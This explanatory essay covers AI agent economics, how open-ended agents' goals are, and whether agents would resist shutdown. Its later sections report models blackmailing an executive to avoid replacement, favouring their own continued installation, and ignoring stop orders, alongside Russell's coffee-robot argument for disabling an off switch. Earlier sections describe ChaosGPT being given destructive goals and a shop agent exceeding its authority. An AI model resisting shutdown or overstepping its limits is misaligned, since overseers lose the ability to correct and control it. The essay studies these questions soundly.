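Suppose a job would take a programmer eight hours at $100 an hour, or $800. An agent attempts it for $20 and succeeds half the time. If someone paid at the same rate needs two hours to check each attempt, a good result costs $440 on average, well below the programmer's $800. If checking takes four hours, the average rises to $840, and hiring the programmer would be cheaper. Even if the agent were free, the company would then only break even. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the checker catches every failure.

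Programming is a natural place for agents to start because automatic tests can do much of the checking at almost no cost. But a lawyer may need nearly as much time to check a long contract for hidden errors as to write it, and a cheaper agent won't reduce that checking time.

Some mistakes will also get past the checker. A tool's wrong answer does harm only if somebody follows it, whereas an agent may have emptied an account before anyone looks. Gwern's trivial proof depends on the agent knowing when to hold back, and a careful buyer would want good evidence that it does before trusting it with money. Dennett's problem with the contract also applies, because nobody can fine or jail the agent. The owner therefore has to cover the losses, and the owner's insurer may insist that a person approve every payment.

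Gwern conceded that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and failures that hit many machines at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He expected people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". That is a large exception, and it covered Auto-GPT, which in 2023 was considerably worse than a person with a chatbot.

He answered those who trusted human approval by arguing that people who supervise good software lose their own skill and start to approve whatever appears on the screen, as drivers do with satellite navigation. The person may then add cost without adding much safety. But even an unthinking approval settles who is responsible, which has some value to a company.

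### Demand for the product, not the agent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the incentives to build a more specific kind of machine. He considered systems that beat the best humans at tasks like scientific research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. He put the chance that such systems would be possible and affordable before 2070 at about 65%, and treated the question of whether anyone would want them separately.

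He found several reasons why people might not. Tasks such as translation or protein classification don't seem to require planning, specialised machines may be more efficient in a factory, and the risks could put people off. He also warned against assuming that an AI will need some ability to do a job because humans use it, since such predictions have a poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of the time had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

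He gave the most weight to an opposing argument, that planning is useful. Selling a product or running an experiment means choosing actions for their likely results, and software that can't do so will be of limited help. A company could also use several programs instead of buying one big agent. In his example, one program proposes business plans, another predicts their earnings, another predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another splits the chosen plan into tasks. Together they could run the company, though no single program does. People could do some of these jobs, but they would increasingly delay the others as the software got faster, which is Amdahl's law again.

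Carlsmith's most useful point for judging Pinker is that producers can have an incentive to make something with a property no customer wants. If customers will pay well for tables and the only cheap wood is flammable, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables. Pinker saw no demand for a machine with the powers of a human mind, but developers could have an incentive to build one without such demand. Customers only had to want translations, computer programs and answered letters, and training one general model had to be cheaper for developers than building a separate program for each. Developers of language models did train general models, and the same model that writes a program can also translate a letter.

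### RAND's model of two economies

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of RAND, a research organisation, estimated what a whole economy might gain from agents. He compared two imaginary economies that start out identical in 2025 and run until 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people. In "Agent World", it can replace them, and the number of agents grows as companies buy more computing hardware. Many of the inputs are highly uncertain, so he ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges.

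In simplified notation, output in the two worlds is

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of agents at work, and ω is the number of human workers that one agent is worth. The constant α, which Sytsma set at 0.35, is the share of output that goes to capital.

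Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). Tool World grew 2.0% a year, barely more than the 1.8% of an economy without AI. By 2045 Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, Agent World's output would be about 1.65 times as large after twenty years.

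Tools came out ahead in about 2% of the runs. In those runs the agents were inefficient and short of computing power, and Tool World's lead was only about 0.1 points a year. It would be a mistake to read this as a 98% chance that agents beat tools, because several of the assumptions favour agents:

- Tools never add to L. If an AI assistant doubles what a bookkeeper gets done, the bookkeeper still counts as one worker, and tools raise output only by speeding up research, which raises A.
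- One agent is worth between one and ten human workers. Sytsma acknowledged that existing systems may be worth less than one, so his range leaves out Gwern's exception for agents that are considerably worse.
- Agents can replace people perfectly in any job, without the costs of coordinating them.
- Someone has solved the safety problems, and the economy adjusts without unemployment or political backlash.

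Sytsma called the growth gap unsurprising because he had defined Tool World so that the human population limits its growth. He presented Agent World as an upper bound.

Sytsma also used the model to calculate how much the safety and stability of Tool World would have to be worth to make up for the lost growth until 2045. He estimated between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output, with the lower figure for a society that strongly dislikes risk. He considered this a fairly low bar if the alternative includes a risk of catastrophe. So someone who agrees with Dennett could accept all of Sytsma's numbers and still choose tools.

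But nobody makes that choice for a whole economy. A company deciding whether to buy an agent considers its own wages, errors and competitors, and gives little thought to the growth of national output by 2045. In most runs, the two worlds also took 10 to 15 years to diverge, so company results from 2026 can't confirm or refute the model.

### What companies bought and what they earned

The broadest evidence on who uses commercial agents comes from the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey of organisations about AI. In May and early June 2026, it collected replies from 1,719 people in 97 countries, according to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* (2026). Each person described their own employer, and nobody audited the answers.

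In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their employer was scaling AI agents, meaning it had moved beyond experiments. This was up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because its own staff could build it with coding agents.

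So demand for agents is real, and it is growing quickly among large companies. It is harder to say how much of it is demand for autonomy, because these figures include agents that stop for a signature before every payment. Plain chatbots are also more widespread than agents. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (2026) quotes McKinsey's finding that 47% of respondents' organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents. A chatbot that only answers questions is a tool, so Karnofsky's picture still describes a lot of what companies use.

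Employers have also been slower to cut staff because of AI than they expected. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year. A year later, only about half that share reported that it had, but the share predicting cuts for the coming year rose to 39%.

The evidence on profit is much weaker. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the year before. Only about 6% credited it with at least 5% of those earnings and called its impact significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

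Amdahl's law is one explanation for the gap. A programmer who finishes a new feature in a tenth of the time will not release it much sooner if it then waits three weeks for a security review. If customers never wanted the feature, finishing it sooner earns nothing. The agents also cost money to run, and about a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

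Competition could also eliminate the buyers' gains. If every accounting firm buys the same agent, they may all cut their prices and earn what they earned before, but a firm that then gave up its agent would be too expensive to compete. Demand for agents can be strong and lasting even if the buyers gain nothing and the benefit goes to their customers and the agents' sellers. The survey can't show how often this happens, though it would fit Dennett's remark about options becoming obligatory.

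The flat 37% is weak evidence that agents don't pay. It covers AI of every kind, and it counts organisations, not money, so a company whose gain from AI grew tenfold in a year still counts once. Diario TI also describes a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics institute, that drew on nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. For much of that time, though, there were no agents worth buying. These figures do rule out the idea that agents had already made most of their users visibly richer by mid-2026. Buyers do not seem discouraged, since 60% of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI in the coming year.

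### Pinker's forecast

The general claim that nobody would pay for agents was wrong, although customers still buy a lot of AI that only gives advice. Pinker's forecast was narrower, and the evidence against it concerns developers and investors.

Some of that evidence was available when Pinker wrote. Google had bought DeepMind, a London company founded to build general AI, in 2014. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed itself to highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is close to the machine Pinker thought nobody would have a reason to build. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, with general AI as the stated aim, and announced a much larger investment in 2023.

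Pinker could fairly reply that investors have often paid for things that never became a business. The same essay mentions nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities, which experts had once said were imminent. If the companies that use AI keep reporting little profit from it, investors may eventually lose patience. But his forecast was about motive, and the motive has lasted more than a decade without proof that the customers would profit.

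## How open-ended the goals given to AI agents are

The dispute over *Superintelligence* was about open-ended goals like the paperclip maker's. How close the AI agents of 2026 come to having such goals depends partly on what people have told them to do. A company that buys an agent may still ask it only to correct a tax rate.

The online shop from the tax example gives a rough scale.

| Kind of goal | What the shop's owner might ask | When the agent can stop | Real cases |
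|---|---|---|---|
| Single bounded task | Correct the Irish tax rate | When the tests pass | Browser agents that fill in forms and place orders, 2025 |
| Long task with many steps | Move the shop to a new payment system | When customers can pay through it | Coding agents that work alone for 45 minutes, 2026 |
| Standing instruction | Watch the inbox and refund anyone whose parcel is lost | When the inbox is clear, until the next email | OpenClaw, 2026 |
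| Open-ended goal | Run the shop at a profit | Never | ChaosGPT, 2023; Project Vend, 2025 |

Standing instructions and open-ended goals both apply indefinitely, but open-ended goals leave more for the agent to decide. When an owner writes a rule for handling complaints about lost parcels, the owner has already chosen the action, and the agent has nothing to do on days without complaints. An agent told to make a profit has to choose its own actions, and there is always more profit to make.

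### Small jobs with nobody watching

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. From 95 candidates, they selected general-purpose products that could act on a computer as well as talk, and that either had a large following or came from a prominent company. They recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test the agents themselves. The developers of only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments.

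To get into the Index, an agent had to be able to pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money". The practical test was much easier than that example suggests. The agent had to use tools at least three times on its own, working from a general description of the task. The agent that fixed the Irish tax rate would have passed. Inclusion in the Index therefore shows that an agent can accept a broad goal, but not that people actually give it one.

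The companies mostly advertise narrower work. Twelve of the agents find and summarise information, eleven automate routine office work such as sales and IT support, and seven use web pages to fill in forms, order goods or make bookings.

Staufer and colleagues also graded autonomy from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes. They placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3, because these assistants carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. They placed browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Perplexity's browser, Comet, gives the user little chance to intervene between the request and the result, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops at checkout for the user's approval.

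Some of the agents with the least supervision had the smallest tasks. An agent that books a restaurant table without supervision is highly autonomous, but its task ends once the restaurant confirms.

### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better evidence on how customers use AI agents after buying them. It draws on sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by software that customers built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or sending a message.

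Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The longest turns were getting longer. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. That threshold then fell slightly, perhaps because many new users had joined and others had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

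People gave Claude Code more freedom as they got used to it. By default, it asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems.

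The agent often stopped to ask the user for clarification, most commonly by offering a choice between approaches. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of these coding sessions look like a person working through a problem with an assistant, a few minutes at a time.

In the wider sample, software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. About 73% of all calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

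These figures probably overstate human involvement. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The sample also counts actions rather than agents, so a coding job with 200 file edits counts 200 times as much as an agent that sends one email. It therefore can't be used to calculate what share of agents run unsupervised, let alone what share have open-ended goals.

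Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, partly because the longest turns had lengthened steadily rather than jumping with each new model release. The steady increase could mean that users were slowly gaining trust, but it could also mean that they were gradually moving to harder projects. Anthropic also sells the product it was assessing.

Its own staff had more practice. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

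### Agents with standing instructions

Thirteen of the 30 products in the Index are for building office agents that act whenever a chosen event occurs. A person picks the events, such as a new email or a change in a customer's record. HubSpot's version asks for approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues found four products, including HubSpot's, that act autonomously but have no documented way for the user to stop them.

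Programmers have similar options. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the engineer Addy Osmani, lists commands in Claude Code for repeating or scheduling work, and an Automations feature in OpenAI's Codex. At the most autonomous end of his scale, software turns a list of reported faults into continuous work for several agents, and a person steps in only when something fails.

OpenClaw brought the same idea to personal assistants. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it for free in November 2025, under an earlier name, and it became hugely popular early the next year. It runs on the user's own computer and takes messages through apps such as WhatsApp. At regular intervals, a "heartbeat" prompts the model to read a list of standing chores and check whether any need attention, so it can act without waiting for a message. Staufer and colleagues wrote that OpenClaw agents and Moltbook,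 a social network where such agents post, had arguably raised public attention and concern to new levels.

Heartbeats also appeared in Anthropic's sample. The study scored groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. One group, in which agents used heartbeats to check that a computer system was healthy, scored 8.0 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk. Such an agent has a modest goal, even though its job never ends.

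The safety of a standing instruction depends on how specific it is. If an assistant's owner replaces "tell me when a bill is due" with "look after my money", the same software has an open-ended goal. Agents in another group of calls in the sample had a goal almost as open-ended, which was to trade cryptocurrency for profit. That group scored 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

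### ChaosGPT

People gave AI agents open-ended goals as soon as the software allowed it. Within days of the release of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, someone told a modified copy to destroy humanity.

The copy was called ChaosGPT, and a video of it appeared on YouTube on 5 April 2023. According to The Decoder, its instructions described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate people, and attain immortality. The user ran it in continuous mode, in which Auto-GPT takes each step without asking for permission.

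According to Know Your Meme, ChaosGPT began by searching Google for nuclear weapons and saving what it found. It also had a Twitter account, but it got no further than collecting information and posting messages. The video of its run had over 119,000 views within a week.

Strictly speaking, ChaosGPT's goal of destroying humanity has an end point, although its goal of immortality doesn't. The user also told it to seek power, so it is no evidence that a machine would start doing so by itself. And it was weak, as one would expect of an agent from early 2023. Still, someone gave an autonomous program a catastrophic goal and published the result, apparently for fun. The software was free, and the user needed only an ordinary OpenAI account to access the model.

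### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a much more serious attempt, in which a model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that spring. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped set it up. The instructions told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its "task is to generate profits", and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

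The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model with a time horizon of about an hour. It searched the web for products, set prices, decided when to reorder, and discussed orders with customers on the office messaging system. It also kept notes, because a full record of the business would have been too long for the model to take in at once. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

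Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 a can next to a staff fridge that had it for free. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices below what it had paid. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes. One pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius announced that it would stop the discounts, but it brought them back within days.

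It also became badly confused. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and the next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never worked out what caused the confusion.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a business with machines in San Francisco, New York and London that by then rarely had a losing week. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given Claudius a customer database and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before it answered a request for a new product.

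Anthropic also added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. In one message, Seymour set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, reported that the shop had taken $2,649.20 so far, and got the remaining gap wrong by about $64. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thought the business might have made money despite Seymour's management.

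Both agents were still easy to lead astray. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of a large amount of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. A person also had to make every purchase, because Anthropic had deliberately given Claudius no means of payment.

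Project Vend is strong evidence that a developer would give an agent an open-ended goal, but weaker evidence that the agent pursued it. The agent gave away tungsten cubes, which an agent focused only on profit would not do. Anthropic suspected that it had trained its models to be too helpful, so they made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. In the shop, this training often outweighed the agent's instructions. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about AI that pursues one goal at the expense of everything else. But in its first report, Anthropic suggested that developers might eventually use reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions, which would make the agent better at running a shop but also more single-minded about profit.

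### Research without a person choosing the questions

The laboratories' own goal of improving their models is much larger and also open-ended, since there is always a better model to build. They want agents to do more of that work.

AI companies have been open about building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, collects several statements from 2025. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft built its developer conference around the "age of AI agents". That autumn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave dates for AI that could do research. The Information reported them as September 2026 for research at the level of an intern and March 2028 for more advanced research.

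On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached the first target. By "research intern" it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those are long bounded tasks on the scale above. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI intends it to work under human supervision. The first of Etzioni's canaries was a program that formulates its own learning problems.

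In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts running time, so an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much as one that finds something. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reasonably describes the agents as doing bounded pieces of work that people have chosen.

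Anthropic published its own figures eleven days later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL4, the model does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic has not reached AL5 in any kind of work it measured.

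In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made over a billion decisions. Monitoring software checks every action before it happens, but only about 50 cases a week go to a person for review. These agents are clearly autonomous, even though somebody else chose their tasks.

The 26% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic calculated it from internal messages and documents, and according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Because Anthropic sells Claude, it also has reasons to want a high number, but its admission that nothing had reached AL5 makes the claim more believable.

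In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. People still controlled the research, and most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

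This supports Anthropic's account of who was in charge, but it measures the speed of progress, not the share of work that Claude leads. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also repeated METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

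### Ordinary use and the exceptions

A skeptic could cite much of this evidence. Most of the commercial work is coding, research and routine office tasks that a person requests and later reviews. Even inside the laboratories, people still choose the research questions. By Etzioni's standard, most agents of 2026 are still tools, as self-driving cars were. In the two best-known open-ended trials, an agent set up as a prank got as far as a Google search, and an agent selling goods from a fridge sold tungsten at a loss.

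That is a good answer to someone who thinks the typical agent already runs a business by itself. It is a weaker answer to the fear of takeover, because a million agents that correct tax rates do not offset one capable agent with a disastrous goal. LeCun's remark about stupidity was about super-intelligent machines, so neither ChaosGPT nor Claudius contradicts it. But it relies on the person who chooses the objective being sensible, and in 2023 anyone with an OpenAI account could choose one, even as a joke.

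It also takes very little to turn a bounded agent into an open-ended one. To run its shop, Anthropic took a general model that customers could already use, gave it some tools and wrote a page of instructions. Running the shop well took much more work, and the agents still needed a lot of help. But customers who give their agents only bounded tasks do so by choice, and could give them an open-ended goal by typing a different request.

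## The claim that a drive for dominance would have to be built in

An agent with a badly chosen goal does limited harm if its owner can switch it off. People who fear a takeover assume that a capable agent would interfere with the switch. Zador and LeCun argued in 2019 that it would have no motive to do so unless somebody gave it one.

### The argument from evolution

Their article in Scientific American makes the case in four steps:

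1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. The goals of living things come from natural selection, which wired survival and reproduction into even the simplest organisms. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so we tend to think the two go together.
3. No AI system went through natural selection, so none needed a survival instinct.
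4. AI will therefore serve whatever goals people set for it, and is unlikely to end up ruling us by accident.

Zador and LeCun suggested that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we would see more easily that intelligence need not bring a drive for dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, though males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun concluded that seeking dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, and added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

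Pinker had argued much the same in 2015, writing that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He found it telling that few of the people predicting these dystopias imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wishing to dominate anyone.

LeCun tweeted a modified version of the argument in 2023. He now expected AI to become more intelligent than people, and compared it to the staff of a politician or business leader, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly don't want the boss's job. He said engineers would design AI to be like them. His argument that AI would be harmless therefore depends on a design that engineers still have to get right, whereas in 2019 it depended only on nobody adding a drive to dominate.

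The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him calling the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being shaped by billions of years of evolution. In Fortune (2023) he adds that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This is a weaker argument than Zador and LeCun's, because a program can pursue a goal without being alive, as the agent that fixed the Irish tax rate did when it kept working until the tests passed.

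Both sides of this dispute accept that intelligence does not supply goals. Bostrom (2012) defended this idea as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He also defended the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Pointing out that intelligence supplies no goals does not rebut this second thesis.

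The weak point is the inference from "AI did not evolve" to "AI will not try to survive". Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, pointed out that evolution can produce a survival instinct, but other processes might too. Similarly, rain makes a lawn wet, but a sprinkler can also wet it during a dry week.

### The coffee robot

On 26 September 2019, a commenter under LeCun's post of the article argued that an AI told by its owner to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with its goal.

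Stuart Russell gave a simpler example, in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off first, and the robot can press a button that disables that person. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

Russell gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. In this milder version of his example, the button disables only the off switch. The robot earns 1 for each coffee it delivers, and before each delivery there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off for good. On a single errand, its expected reward is 0.99 if the switch works and 1 if it doesn't, so disabling the switch gains 0.01.

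Now suppose the owner wants a coffee every day. The robot makes its delivery on day n only if nobody has switched it off on any morning up to then, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. The expected number of deliveries over n days is

E = 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ = 99 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Length of the job | Expected coffees, switch working | Expected coffees, switch disabled | Gain from disabling it | Highest failure rate at which trying still pays |
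|---|---|---|---|---|
| One errand | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 30 days | 25.8 | 30 | 4.2 | 14% |
| 365 days | 96.5 | 365 | 268.5 | 74% |
| No end | 99 | No limit | No limit | Anything below 100% |

LeCun replied that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. He was right about a single errand. Even before the delivery, the robot's reason to avoid being turned off is so weak that a very small penalty for touching its off switch would outweigh it.

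If the errand is daily, there is always another coffee to fetch, so the motive lasts until the final day. LeCun's reply also did not apply to the stock-market example that started the exchange, because that goal is open-ended.

The same reasoning answers a question Pinker asked in 2015: why would an intelligent system want to disable its safeguards? A system whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable any safeguard that could stop it from doing so.

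### Other plans and weaker motives

Zador objected that killing people might keep the coffee-fetching robot from being switched off but wasn't a natural or likely solution. He compared it to answering 642 and minus 638 when asked for two numbers that add up to four. He argued that attacking people would put the coffee at risk, because they would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. A robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch.

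The last column of the table shows the effect of retaliation, assuming that the owner scraps the robot before it has delivered anything if its attempt on the switch fails. For a single errand, the attempt is a mistake if it fails more than 1% of the time. For a year of deliveries, it is still worthwhile with a 73% failure rate. Zador's objection is therefore strong for short jobs but weak for long ones. On the forcefield, Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid.

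LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. His evidence was that animals that don't live in groups, such as orangutans, don't try to dominate. His claim can't be true in general for the coffee robot, because staying on matters exactly as much as the work it has left. Staying on was worth 0.01 coffees on the single errand and 268 over the year.

The orangutans show that a fairly intelligent creature can get by without seeking power, which suggests that engineers might be able to build a machine that doesn't seek it either. But orangutans are a poor guide to how machines will react to an off switch, since an orangutan with no wish to dominate still runs from a tiger. The article's own elephant example suggests that incentives matter, as the males fight because the winners get to mate.

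Turner was trying to prove theorems about instrumental goals at the time, and he later called the whole exchange "really, really confused". He thought the two sides should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a particular environment and a range of objectives a system might have. But he credited the article with one good question, which was why an objective that people choose must reward seeking power.

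In 2021 Turner and colleagues published a proof that the best policies in a broad class of decision problems tend to seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions how much we can learn from such theorems about the danger from real AI. Turner himself now considers it a misconception to treat a reward as specifying a goal, as he had done in his review. Rewards change how a network behaves during training, but they don't necessarily give it the goal of earning more reward. The coffee robot maximises its reward because Russell defined it that way, and only tests can show whether a trained language model does anything similar.

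### Models that learned of their replacement

The best-known test, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), covered 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the emails that a new executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had instructions to promote American interests, a goal its replacement would not share. Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to protect the model's goals.

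Anthropic ran the story 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

Some models also misbehaved when Anthropic removed the clash of goals and described the replacement simply as an improvement. This doesn't fit Russell's example well, because a robot that cares only about coffee should step aside for one that will fetch it more reliably. Something other than an assigned goal must have contributed to the behaviour. When there was neither a clash of goals nor a threat of replacement, no model misbehaved.

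Anthropic stressed that models generally preferred ethical options when these were available, and that it knew of no such misbehavior in real use. In a separate experiment, Anthropic told Claude to judge whether the situation was a test before acting. Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models are biased towards staying installed, without using a dramatic scenario. They made up 1,000 comparisons between an installed AI system and a slightly better candidate, and asked 23 models whether to upgrade. Each model judged every comparison twice, once as the installed system and once as the candidate. The two systems' scores were the same both times, so a model that went only by the evidence would give the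 same answer in both roles.

The researchers counted how often a model favoured whichever system it was playing. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. When playing the installed system, models raised switching costs and risks that they dismissed when playing the candidate. They did this most when the candidate was only slightly better. Instructions to accept replacement cut the rate from 77% to 32% for one Qwen model, and from 33% to 3% for a version that reasons at length.

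This could be a sign of self-preservation, or the models may have been arguing for whichever role they were given. They argued for the candidate even though it was not yet in use and had no position to protect. To check, Migliarini and colleagues had the models compare the two systems without taking either role. These neutral verdicts agreed better with the ones the models gave as the candidate, which suggests that the installed role was the main source of the inconsistency. Still, the models were only giving advice, and a low rate doesn't always mean good judgement. In a version with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recommended replacing itself with almost any rival, including some with worse scores.

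### Orders to stop an ordinary job

In *ShutdownMod*, the test closest to everyday work, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents doing programming tasks, including sessions with real developers, and at various points inserted an order to stop. One order said that the requesting team had cancelled the task, another that the agent had used 95% of its budget. The agent could check a signature to see whether the order came from its trusted operator.

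Seven models went through 63,000 trials in all. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. No model complied every time. In most failures on the benchmark tasks, the model simply carried on with the work.

Some of the agents' stated reasons sound a lot like the coffee robot's. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the set of tasks, the agent said that the task came first. In others it said it had nearly finished. When ordered to stop because of the budget, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Other agents called the order suspicious, usually without checking the signature, or gave no reason.

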